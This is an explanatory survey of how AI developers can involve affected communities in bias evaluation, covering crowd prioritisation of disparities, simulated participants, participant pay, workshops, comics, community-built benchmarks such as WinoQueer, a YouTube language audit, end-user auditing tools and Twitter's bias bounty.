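Testers sometimes have more disparities than they can investigate and ask a crowd to choose among them. Alexander, Li and colleagues tried this with everyday decisions in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 play 20 characters from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. Each character chose between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse.

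The researchers collected 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They deliberately searched for such cases and rewrote scenarios that showed no difference, so the number does not show how common these biases are. They then showed 306 of the cases, two at a time, to 500 US adults recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants made 8,010 choices about which case deserved priority in a review of AI bias.

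The highest-ranked case was about socialising before a job interview, and the lowest was about extending a child's bedtime reading. Participants favoured cases with high stakes and cases in which every character from a group made the same choice. The size of the disparity predicted their priorities only for political ideology. When different people saw the same pair of cases, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The combined ranking still contained real information, since 70 cases stood out as clearly higher or lower in priority, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

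The written explanations are a reason for caution, because participants tended to read a disparity as a claim about real people and judge whether it was believable. They objected to differences that seemed stereotyped, arbitrary or exaggerated, but often accepted those that seemed realistic. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant complained that the AI made women look scared, but another thought the behaviour fitted women. In a second case, male characters called caregivers more often than female ones did, and a participant rejected the result, saying that women are "more attentive to children's needs".

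Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall. In one case, which ranked 276th of 306, every non-binary character chose to make their own name tag instead of taking a preprinted one. Alexander and colleagues could not establish why it ranked so low, though part of the reason may be that some participants found the behaviour believable. A general crowd is a poor guide to stereotypes that many of its members share, and the researchers recommend recruiting people from the groups that a case portrays.

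### Recording disagreement

Recruiting people from affected communities does not help if developers then average their answers with everyone else's. Suppose 100 people rate an image captioner that labels a mosque "church", and ten of them are Muslim. Eight of the ten object, as do nine of the other 90. Overall, 17% object, so a majority vote would not flag the label. Counting the groups separately shows that 80% of the Muslim raters object, compared with 10% of the others.

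An average for each group can still hide disagreement within the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the men's ratings were 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, and the women's were 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Both groups average 0.375, but only one person, a woman, found the comment very offensive.

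The voting rule also affects how much bias raters appear to find. Pfohl and colleagues counted an answer as biased in one analysis if most raters said so, and in another if any rater did. The second rule produced higher rates of bias and larger differences between the groups of raters. It would have caught the answer about skin thickness, which a majority vote missed, but it also produces more false alarms. If each rater wrongly reports 8% of sound answers, and they err independently, three raters together will wrongly report about 22%. I would therefore use a single objection as a reason to look further, but not to estimate how common bias is.

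A useful record includes every rating, the rater's reason, and any background they have shared. The reasons matter because two people can object to the same output on opposite grounds, one because it repeats a stereotype and the other because it contradicts one. A summary should give the number of raters and objections in each group, and state a minority's objection even if the case ranks low. In very small groups, background details could reveal who a rater is, a risk that *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also raises.

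A survey of a community can underrepresent the minorities within it. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, surveyed 203 Jewish people about antisemitic stereotypes. They asked about cultural background and religious denomination so that they could include a range of experience, but most respondents were white, American and Ashkenazi, and very few were Sephardi or Mizrahi. The researchers had too little material to report separate results for most subgroups. Anyone using such a survey should say whose views it mostly contains, because "the Jewish community" is too broad a description of these respondents.

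### Simulated participants

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, especially from small groups, and the work can distress participants. Some developers and researchers therefore use a language model instead. They prompt it to answer as, say, a blind person living in America, and treat its output as a blind person's response. A model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, and companies already sell simulated users for product research.

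In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether four models from 2023, including GPT-4, gave answers more like those of people who held an identity or those of outsiders imitating them. They collected answers from both groups for each of 16 identities, with 3,200 human participants in total.

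When asked what it is like to belong to a group, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers attribute such answers to the training text, which often mentions a group but rarely indicates whether the author belongs to it.

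The models also gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. Their non-binary characters often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real non-binary participants described a wider range of pronouns and experiences. Wang and colleagues think training is again the cause, because it rewards a model for producing the most likely text. Making the output more random did not solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's. Using names typical of Black Americans instead of the label "Black" often made the answers more like those of Black participants, but differences remained.

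A more modest use of a model is to have it process people's written descriptions of their own experiences. Felkner and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave it answers from their survey of Jewish people and an earlier survey of LGBTQ+ people, and asked it to extract the stereotypes as short phrases for a bias benchmark. Human annotators had already done this, and the researchers made the model's task easier by prompting it once for each phrase the annotators had found.

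In the LGBTQ+ data, 38% of the model's phrases were correct and another 22% needed only grammatical repairs. But 31% expressed something the respondent had not written, and 6% expressed the opposite. For lesbian respondents, 29% of the phrases expressed the opposite. Some had reported being catcalled, and the model turned this into the claim that lesbians catcall others. It also relied on a few familiar stereotypes, such as promiscuity, and so lost much of the detail the researchers had gone to the community to collect.

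The resulting benchmarks were poor substitutes. When the researchers scored language models on both versions, scores on the model-written LGBTQ+ items explained only 14% of the variation in scores on the human-written ones (R² = 0.14). The figure for the Jewish items was 73%. GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer reversals and inventions. A developer can check this by repeating the comparison on a sample that people have already annotated.

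The best recent evidence for simulation comes from a narrower task. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared the estimates with the judgements of at least 50 members of that group. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group.

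For women's judgements, a model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women saying whether they themselves found the comment toxic. This is possible because the expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Here, "bias" has its statistical meaning, the average distance from the true value. A randomly chosen woman's answer is unbiased in this sense, but one answer is weak evidence of what women in general think. The model's estimate may be consistently off, but it varies little. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's answers will typically be off by about 24 percentage points, and the average of fifty by about 7. The model's estimate is therefore more accurate than a very small panel's, but it loses this advantage once a developer can afford a larger panel.

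Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 openly available models against 43,402 ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, comparing the whole spread of each group's ratings instead of the average. With no instructions about identity, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Telling a model to judge as a member of a particular group moved its ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two characteristics, such as race and gender, increased it further.

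The two 2026 results are compatible. Amin and colleagues asked models for a percentage, which does not require them to reproduce disagreement within the group. Their direct comparison with human estimates also covered only gender, and Occhipinti and colleagues found that how well models matched people differed most between races and hardly at all between men and women. Amin and colleagues still recommend human participants for small or very specific groups, and where people's participation matters in its own right. For example, a model could not have spoken for welfare recipients in Amsterdam, even if it had predicted what the city's Participation Council would say about welfare scoring.

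In both studies, the researchers supplied every text and the model only judged it, so neither study tested whether a model can discover a bias. This makes simulation more promising for sorting a long list of outputs or trying out survey questions before real people see them than for finding harms that nobody has listed. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* proposes a compromise in which human ratings correct the model's, and more of the human ratings come from the groups where the model does worst. That should improve the estimates, but it gives those groups more of the work.

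### Pay, distress and unpaid work

A typical academic study offers raters up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, according to Dai. The workshop's participants were unsure how such low pay affects who takes part. Wang and colleagues paid more, at $12 an hour, and Alexander and colleagues paid about $19. Low pay is unfair to raters, and it may bias the results by leaving out people who cannot afford to work for so little.

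Paying people for this work does not prevent distress. Felkner and colleagues describe annotators who spent hours reading detailed accounts of violence and hatred against their own communities, and they compare the work to content moderation, which can cause post-traumatic stress. Survey respondents could protect themselves by skipping questions or leaving at any time, but an annotator still has to read all the answers. The researchers had hoped GPT-3.5-Turbo would take over this reading, but it made so many errors that someone would have had to read the original accounts anyway to check its phrases.

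A broader objection, which Cha raised about personalised systems, is that developers leave unpaid testing to the people a system serves worst. Community groups face a similar problem when they build tests themselves. Felkner and colleagues point out that without funding, these groups must either ask annotators to work for nothing or give up the project.

Participation is not always an imposition. Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, note that affected people have demanded to be included when others evaluate AI. But wanting a say does not mean agreeing to work for nothing. The kind of say people get also matters. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on public tests of generative AI, distinguishes instrumental feedback from deliberative feedback. Rating outputs gives a developer useful data, but people who deliberate can also argue about what the system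 should do, or whether it should exist.

The other reply is to pay people, which is straightforward when a developer recruits them and assigns the work. It is harder with volunteers who report problems on their own, because paying for each report may attract people who mainly want the money. If a developer needs extra ratings from a minority group because its model does worst there, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* recommends telling those raters about the heavier workload and paying them accordingly.

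## Gathering community input before release

The earlier a developer asks people about a system, the more of it can still change. Before a design exists, people can discuss what the system should do or argue against building it. Later, they can criticise particular design choices. They can also describe harms they have encountered elsewhere, and the developer can write tests for them. Several of the best-documented examples concern systems already in use, but a developer could apply the same methods to a planned system.

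### Workshops on what a system should do

Public schools in Hawai'i have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and teachers there are quickly adopting generative AI. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 22 public elementary school teachers on O'ahu what a tool for auditing generative AI systems should do. They held four one-hour workshops of four to seven teachers each.

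The teachers first described how they used AI and what worried them about it. The researchers then showed them real outputs, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a conversation in which a chatbot played Captain Cook. Finally, the teachers designed tools. In the first two workshops they sketched as many ideas as they could in about ten minutes. In the last two, small groups chose one of those ideas and drew a storyboard of a teacher using it.

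Some of the teachers' worries concerned factual errors. One had found that ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about Maui. Others concerned harms that a fact-checker would miss. Teachers objected to the pineapple puzzle because plantations were part of Hawai'i's colonisation, and they suggested taro instead. In generated pictures of a "modern classroom in Hawai'i", all the children seemed to be Polynesian, and one group thought the room looked like it was from the 1980s.

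One group of teachers wanted a tool that shows who taught the author of a source. Hawaiian stories and proverbs often have several legitimate interpretations, and these teachers decide whether to trust one by looking at the line of teachers behind it. An ordinary citation tool, which links an answer to a document, is more useful when the document is either right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues had planned to make a general-purpose auditing tool for Hawai'i's teachers but dropped that plan after the workshops. They have not built or tested any of the teachers' designs, and tracing sources this way would be hard because many are not online.

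The workshops also show that a developer who holds only one session could mistake one group's views for the community's. Some teachers in the second workshop saw nothing wrong with the pineapple puzzle, and teachers there had never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp that the image generator had misrepresented. A Native Hawaiian teacher in the fourth workshop rejected the same picture and said that new arrivals from the mainland would use it without thinking twice. The groups also disagreed about who should run an auditing tool. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

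Even four workshops reached only elementary school teachers who volunteered to stay after work, and no pupils or community elders. Each session also included a presentation on AI's uses and biases, so the results are weak evidence of what the teachers would have raised unprompted.

### Comics that explain design choices

People without technical knowledge find it hard to criticise a statistical model, because the important choices are often buried in technical reports. To address this, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) turned such reports into comics for *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*.

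The reports described a model that a US county uses to rank homeless people for housing. The county has housing for fewer than half of those who need it. It used to rank applicants with a questionnaire that covered matters such as exchanging sex for money. The county worried that these questions distressed people and produced unreliable answers, so it switched to the model, which uses an applicant's government records. The model predicts how likely each of three things is over the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency-room visits, a publicly funded stay in a mental health hospital, and a jail booking. It combines these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the applicant's place on the waiting lists.

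Kuo and colleagues spoke to 12 people who were or had been homeless, four county workers who ran the model every day, and five staff of non-profit services. They met each person alone, because homeless people might not speak freely in front of county workers. They had drawn eight comics, one for each stage of development, from defining the problem to collecting feedback after launch. Each comic worked in the same way:

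1. The opening panels told a story that led up to a design choice. In the comic about the model, the choice was how to measure someone's risk of harm from homelessness.
2. The next panel was blank except for an open question, and the participant said what they would do.
3. The researcher shared a few anonymous answers from earlier participants, including people in the other groups, and asked for a reaction.
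4. The last panel revealed what the county had actually done, and the participant compared it with their own idea.

The comics didn't specify the main character's gender, so that participants could talk about the character instead of themselves. The comic about whether the county was solving the right problem came last, when participants understood the system best. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, and participants received $60 per session.

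| What the objection concerned | What participants said |
|---|---|
| The decision to build it | The county should provide more housing or prevent homelessness instead of ranking people. |
| The model | Emergency visits and jail stays measure what people cost the county more than what they suffer. Someone newly on the street may be in great danger and still get a low score. |
| The data | People who avoid hospitals because staff have mistreated them leave few records. Other records are out of date. |
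| How the county uses it | Workers who disagree with a score can ask for another assessment, but feel discouraged from doing so. |

Some people gave detailed reasons for these objections. A county worker described people who had visited the emergency room every week and then stopped. Some had moved into tents and were probably sicker than before, but from their records they would appear to have recovered. A formerly homeless man explained how a gap in the records can arise. He had gone to a hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times.

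An ordinary bias test would probably miss this problem. An analyst would compare the model's predictions with the hospital visits and jail bookings that followed. If someone avoids hospitals, gets a low score and then makes no hospital visits, the test counts the prediction as correct. The participants were questioning whether visits and bookings were the right outcomes to predict, which the test doesn't check.

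Kuo and colleagues did not check these objections against the county's records, so the objections are well-informed hypotheses. The county could test some of them, for instance by finding out what happened to people whose emergency visits stopped. Others are disagreements about values that no data would settle. One service provider thought the model could not be fair if it ignored race, while several homeless participants wanted race left out.

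The main weakness of the exercise was its timing. The county had already been using the model for more than two years, and by then an objection to ranking people at all had little chance of success. Under the old system, service providers had been able to discuss the questions at least once a year. The county held a few sessions about the model before launch, but workers and providers remembered no follow-up. One reason for the lack of follow-up was a belief within the county that people without technical training had nothing useful to say about the model, which these interviews contradict. Amsterdam consulted its welfare recipients before its pilot, but only after spending about two years on the design. Kuo and colleagues recommend using the comics while a system is still an idea, with the last panel showing the proposal. Their study did not compare the comics with ordinary interviews, so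 it does not show how much the drawings themselves helped.

### Turning a survey into a benchmark

A survey reaches more people than a workshop but learns less from each of them. It suits a developer who wants a long list of harms to test for. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *WinoQueer*, made such a list into a benchmark for bias against LGBTQ+ people. (GPT-3.5-Turbo later distorted answers from this survey when researchers tried to automate the work.) They proceeded in four steps:

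1. They asked 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them.
2. They read all the answers and reduced the most common stereotypes about each group to short phrases, 182 in total.
3. They inserted the phrases into 11 sentence templates, along with first names, pronouns and nine identities, such as "lesbian" and "nonbinary".
4. They paired each sentence with a copy that replaced the identity with "straight", "heterosexual", "cis" or "cisgender". This gave 45,540 pairs.

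Most of the items are offensive. A harmless one can be made from the phrase "have blue hair", which Dutch respondents contributed to a later version:

- Queer people have blue hair.
- Straight people have blue hair.

The test measures which sentence a language model finds more likely. With a model such as BERT, which fills in missing words, the tester hides one shared word at a time and records the probability that the model gives it:

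sentence score = log P(people) + log P(have) + log P(blue) + log P(hair)

Each probability depends on the rest of the sentence, including "queer" or "straight". The tester does not score those two words themselves, since one may simply be more common than the other. For models such as GPT-2, which write from left to right, each probability depends only on the words that come before. The bias score then counts the pairs:

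bias score = 100 × pairs in which the LGBTQ+ sentence scores higher ÷ all pairs

A score of 50 means that the model has no overall preference. The 20 models that Felkner and colleagues tested scored between about 56 and 80, with an average of 66.5. They then fine-tuned 16 of the models, that is, trained them further, on text about LGBTQ+ topics. The average for these 16 fell from 66.5 to 57.2 after training on news articles, and to 49.5 after training on tweets. (These averages match the individual results in the paper, but the average reductions printed beside them are about a point too large.)

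After training on tweets, half of the models scored below 50 and one scored 37, so their average of 49.5 is close to the ideal of 50 partly because high and low scores cancel out. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined what a score below 50 means. They attribute the better result from tweets than from news to the community's own voice. However, they selected the tweets by hashtags and the bill numbers of anti-trans legislation without checking who wrote them, and tweets differ from news in many other ways.

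The models date from 2018 to 2022, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark. Once a community's answers become public test items, later research can misdescribe the test. *PRIDE* (2025) measures bias with WinoQueer but credits it to the wrong researchers. It also describes a score above 50 as a preference for the sentence about the dominant group, the reverse of the original definition.

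### What gets lost in the test items

Respondents to the original survey were mostly American, and researchers have since adapted the benchmark for Norwegian, German and Dutch. Translation alone took Morch and Braun a lot of work in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026), because Google Translate rendered "straight" as the German word for a straight line in roughly 10,000 places. They also surveyed 103 German-speaking LGBTQ+ people, who reported 430 experiences of bias, and used those reports to make a second set of items.

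Across eight models, the average bias score was 49.3 on the translated items and 56.3 on the local ones. A developer with only the translation would have concluded that the models had no overall preference. For non-binary people, the average was higher on the translated items (68.7) than on the local ones (35.7). Morch and Braun think that translated sentences may fail to trigger stereotypes that Germans express in other words. They also point out that the local set is small and covers a different mix of identities, so local wording may explain only part of the gap.

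For *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) asked 43 Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people whether they recognised the American stereotypes. They kept the 145 of 171 that at least 30% of respondents with an opinion recognised, which is a low threshold. Respondents also contributed 22 new stereotypes. The average score over 13 models was 50.5, which again looks neutral, but an overall score can hide differences between subgroups even in a benchmark that the community helped to write. One small Llama model preferred the stereotype in 96% of pairs about non-binary people and in only 6% of pairs about gay men.

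Some of the biases that Dutch respondents described did not fit any of the 11 templates, so Beuk and Spanakis left them out. The templates work for stereotypes that fit into one sentence about a group, but they would not work for a chatbot that gives worse advice to a user who mentions a same-sex partner, or for the Hawaiian teachers' complaint about whose version of history a chatbot tells. The respondents also rated how offensive each stereotype was, which can miss other problems. They did not find "are survivors" offensive, although such a phrase can still force a particular story on people.

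Beuk and Spanakis warn that scores on these tests do not reliably predict bias in actual use. A model may assign a high probability to a stereotype but never write it in a conversation. Both 2026 studies tested small, openly available models, so their results provide little evidence about the chatbots most people use.

In these benchmarks, the community supplied or checked the stereotypes, while researchers chose the format and the scoring rule. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Lalani and colleagues (2025) gave the community a larger role in Samiksha, an evaluation of health chatbots in India built with civil-society organisations and community members. Community feedback shaped which health questions to test, how to build the benchmark, and how to score the answers. This could capture harms that a fixed template would exclude, because the community can also say what a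 good answer looks like.

### Letting people's worries set the questions of an audit

Community input can also determine what an audit measures. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) drew on about eight months of research with 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic where Russian is still an official language. Parents and teachers there believed YouTube was making children prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. The researchers saw children watch 74 videos, 70 of which were in Russian. Most audits of recommendation systems look for problems such as misinformation or political extremism, and would not have measured the language of the videos.

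The families also influenced how the audit worked. Children found videos on the homepage, through searches and through suggestions while browsing, so the researchers tested all three. They wrote programs that posed as users, known as sock puppets, and ran them on computers in Kyrgyzstan. Students in Bishkek then labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand, because the available software could not recognise spoken Kyrgyz.

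Searches for children's interests brought up more Russian videos than searches for adults' interests, even when the researchers entered every term in both Kyrgyz and Russian. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft", returned mostly Russian videos. In another test, a sock puppet watched ten Kyrgyz children's videos and then browsed for eight steps. At first it got more recommendations in Kyrgyz than in any other language, but by the last step English and wordless videos outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. Sock puppets that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults, or Russian videos for children, kept getting videos mostly in the same language.

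This confirms much of what the parents suspected. A shortage of Kyrgyz videos does not explain the result, since two Kyrgyz children's channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours. But the parents mainly feared Russian, while English and wordless videos overtook Kyrgyz in the browsing test. The audit also measured recommendations, not how children speak. Some Bishkek parents speak mostly Russian to their children, so YouTube is unlikely to be the only influence on how those children speak.

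Because the researchers knew how families used their devices, they could test a remedy. When a sock puppet watched Kyrgyz videos as an adult before acting as a child, its recommendations contained more Kyrgyz content. Parents could get the same effect by sharing a device with their children.

Escher and colleagues then repeated the audit in Algeria, a former French colony, where they expected to find French videos. YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran. The researchers had not asked Algerian families what worried them, so they could not say whether this result was good, bad or irrelevant.

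### Cost, time and reach

| Method | People | Time | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops, Zhao and colleagues | 22 teachers | Four one-hour sessions | Harms in one setting, ideas for tools, disagreements within the community |
| Comics, Kuo and colleagues | 21 people | 108 minutes each | Objections to the goal, model, data and use |
| Survey and benchmark, Felkner and colleagues | 295 people | One online survey, then coding and testing | Many short stereotypes, and a score that can be recalculated for each new model |
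| Home visits and audit, Escher and colleagues | 15 families | About eight months, then the audit | A harm that outsiders had not measured, and how often it occurs |

Payments to participants are a small part of the cost. They came to $1,260 for the comics and $880 in gift cards for the Hawaiian workshops. Analysis takes much longer than the conversations. Kuo and colleagues had 38 hours of recordings, and at least two people worked through each transcript. For the YouTube audit, students earned nine cents per video and at least two checked each one, so labelling cost at least $1,900. A benchmark also takes a lot of work at the start, but it takes little work to rerun on the next version of a model.

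A developer with little time could begin with a few workshops in different parts of a community, then use a survey to find out how many people share the concerns. About 20 people can reveal a problem but are too few to show how widespread it is. The Dutch survey had people rate the American stereotypes, each of which got between six and nine ratings. It did not have people rate the 22 new ones, so some of those may rest on a single person's experience.

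## Having users test a system

People in a workshop or survey mostly describe harms they already know about. If they can try the system themselves, they can find new ones and test a suspicion on the spot. Organisers have three main ways to arrange this:

- In an end-user audit, people without technical training lead the investigation, usually with a tool built for them. It suits a developer who wants to know what particular people object to and can give each of them an hour or so.
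- A bias bounty is a contest or standing offer that rewards people for demonstrating bias. It suits problems that take days of work to demonstrate, in a system that the developer is willing to share.
- In public red teaming, members of the public come to an organised event and try to draw harmful outputs from a system. It suits a chatbot or image generator that anyone can use without preparation.

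All three depend on access. Job applicants can't audit a hiring tool that only employers can run, unless someone gives them a copy or a set of its past decisions.

### How people decide what to try

Before their diary study, DeVos and colleagues watched the same 23 people search Google Images for biased results while thinking aloud. Many started from a prejudice they had seen elsewhere. One searched for "maid" because of the film *The Help*, in which the maids are Black women. Another tried "gamer" after talking with a partner about how male the video game community is. Others followed hints on the screen, including one who typed "nagging" and noticed that the search box kept suggesting "wife".

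In the diaries, 74 of the 160 reports came from everyday use and 86 from deliberately looking for bias. Google Images makes bias fairly easy to look for because it shows a whole grid of results, so a user can see at a glance when nearly everyone in them is white. A chatbot gives one answer at a time, so its users have to collect several answers and compare them.

Participants' beliefs also limited what they recognised as bias. One saw no problem in the pictures for "beautiful woman" because they felt that women should wear makeup. Another thought that a page of white male professors would be fair if most professors were white men. Seven participants took the results as evidence about the world, and an image search can mislead such users about the facts they would need to recognise its bias. One of them saw mostly women in a set of pictures and concluded that the field must be mostly female.

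Ten participants said they found it hard to tell whether a bias was real. The researchers found that only 77 of the 160 reports described both something an algorithm had done and a harm. They then asked groups of three to five participants to discuss a selection of the reports. The groups asked good questions, such as whether someone who had reported male-dominated YouTube recommendations often watched similar videos. But discussion was slow, and after the first workshop the researchers cut the number of reports from 11 to six.

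### Auditing a toxicity model from 20 ratings

Publishers such as *The New York Times* use a model called Perspective API to score how toxic readers' comments are, and may hold or reject comments that score high. To find out where the model differs from their own judgement, a reader would normally have to rate thousands of comments. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) reduced this to about 20 with IndieLabel, a tool they introduced in *End-User Audits*. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how a session works:

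1. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the border between toxic and non-toxic.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a small model that predicts how the auditor would rate a much larger set of comments.
3. The auditor chooses a topic, or creates one from a list of words, and sees a chart of where Perspective API agrees and disagrees with the predicted ratings.
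4. The auditor reads the comments behind the disagreements, picks examples and writes a report for the developer.

The prediction uses collaborative filtering, which streaming services use to recommend films that people with similar tastes enjoyed. It needs a dataset that records each earlier rater's individual ratings, not just the average for each comment. In this simplified example, ratings run from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The auditor has rated three comments, and the tool has to predict the auditor's rating of the fourth.

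| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 0 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Rater A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

On the first three comments, the auditor's ratings differ from A's by a total of 0 points, from B's by 6 and from C's by 2. One simple rule gives each rater a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + total difference), which is 1 for A, 1/7 for B and 1/3 for C. The prediction is then the weighted average of their ratings of comment 4:

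predicted rating = (1 × 0 + 1/7 × 4 + 1/3 × 1) ÷ (1 + 1/7 + 1/3) ≈ 0.6

If the toxicity model gives this comment a 3, the tool shows a large disagreement, and the auditor may have found a harmless comment that the model wrongly flags. IndieLabel learns its predictions from far more data than this, but it also relies on raters who resemble the auditor.

Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool, each taking about half an hour to audit several topics. They found problems that experts had already documented and some that had received little attention. The model missed veiled hate that spreads stigma, and it flagged slurs that the targeted communities had reclaimed. Its over-flagging of posts about race was already at least partly known, although Stanford HAI also counts it among the topics that experts had been unaware of. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic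 Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, cites earlier research in which the model gave higher toxicity scores to text containing racial identity terms.

The auditors did not always agree. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed in every case. Developers still have to choose between these positions, but the audit makes them aware of the choice.

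The main risk is that the predicted ratings misstate the auditor's views. Suppose comment 4 is a veiled insult that Raters A and C did not recognise, but the auditor would rate it 4 because it targets a group she belongs to. The tool still predicts 0.6, and if the toxicity model also scores the comment low, the chart shows agreement and she has no reason to open it. Such misses are most likely for people whose views few earlier raters shared. It does less damage when the tool wrongly predicts a disagreement, because she reads a comment before reporting it and can see the mistake. An organiser can estimate how serious the problem is by asking each auditor to rate some extra, randomly chosen comments and comparing those ratings with the predictions.

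A public version of IndieLabel sends reports to the AI Vulnerability Database, which is independent of the model's developer. This creates a record, but the developer doesn't have to respond. Michelle Lam told Stanford HAI that auditors who work without a developer's cooperation have to rely on public pressure.

### Auditing an image generator

An image generator has no fixed set of outputs to rate, so the auditor has to decide what to ask for. Deng and colleagues designed WeAudit around six activities, which auditors can repeat in any order:

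1. Explore: the auditor enters one prompt, or two side by side, and can look at worked examples from a collection of 50.
2. Inspect: the auditor compares the pictures, including those from earlier prompts.
3. Reflect: the auditor considers whom the pictures might harm. Each worked example explains a harm and encourages the auditor to think of similar ones that would affect them or people they care about.
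4. Report: a form asks what the auditor saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. Developers may not adopt the suggested fix, but it helps them understand the complaint.
5. Discuss: other auditors comment on the report in a forum.
6. Verify: other people say whether the report is clear and whether they understand why its author considers the output harmful.

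The form addresses a problem Deng and colleagues saw in early trials. One person who compared pictures of "rich people" and "poor people" noticed that all the poor people wore the same style of dress, but could not explain why this was wrong.

In the main study, 45 students at a US university audited Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, for 40 minutes and could then use the forum for three weeks. Most of the testing took place in the 40-minute session. The students submitted 164 reports, and 17 of the students posted 62 comments.

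Comparing pictures from different prompts seems to have helped users most, and they did so in about 74% of the reports. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those of "Indian people", which were of much higher quality. The student, who came from Pakistan, called this unfair to people like them.

Students who looked at more of the worked examples submitted more reports per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but those who viewed many often submitted close variations on what they had seen. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. The tool showed students which topics others had neglected, which encouraged some to try one, but the imbalance remained. A practitioner suggested paying a bonus for categories nobody had covered.

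Deng and colleagues then had 84 crowdworkers check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers said they understood why a report's author found the output harmful. But a checker could understand a report that was wrong, such as a complaint about a difference that would disappear with more pictures, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many reports were correct. In a few cases, every researcher understood the harm but most of the crowdworkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people whose groups were poorly represented among the checkers.

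Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI for a living also read the reports. They said the reasons would help them act, and all ten wanted to use side-by-side comparison when they involve users. Several would prioritize reports that surprised other users, one because such outputs might attract media attention. Deng and colleagues object that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people affected. The practitioners were reading about a system outside their own work, so the study can't show whether they would have changed a product in response.

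The students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. Some students who submitted few reports relative to the number of prompts they tried wrote reports that practitioners singled out as especially valuable. Paying per report would therefore leave much of the work unpaid, but one practitioner worried that paying for exploration would attract people who only pretend to explore. Paying for a supervised session of fixed length avoids most of the problem.

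### Twitter's bias bounty

In 2021, Twitter held a contest for outsiders to assess the harms of its image-cropping model, after its own researchers had measured the model's preferences by race and gender. Twitter (2021) called the contest the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. Anyone could enter through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Entrants received the model and the cropping code and had a week, from 30 July to 6 August, to build their assessments. Twitter said successful entries would combine quantitative and qualitative methods.

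Four judges from AI and information security graded the entries with a rubric from Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, according to Tech Brew (2021). The five prizes came to $7,000. Four of the winning entries showed the following:

| Prize | What the entry showed |
|---|---|
| First place, $3,500 | The model favoured faces that were slim, young and smooth-skinned, with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features |
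| Second place, $1,000 | It disfavoured people with white or grey hair |
| Third place, $500 | It favoured Latin script over Arabic script in bilingual memes |
| Most innovative, $1,000 | It favoured emoji with lighter skin tones |

These descriptions come from Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* and 9to5Mac. The bias towards light skin was already known, but Twitter's published tests had not compared people by age or looked at writing systems, so the contest found biases the company had not looked for. The prizes were small, though Twitter probably spent much more on staff time.

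Entrants had to run a model, design a study and write it up within a week, which is much harder than posting two photographs and looking at the preview. Lam, Pan and colleagues point out that some entrants succeeded without expertise in machine learning, but Tech Brew noted that it was unclear how much members of affected communities would take part.

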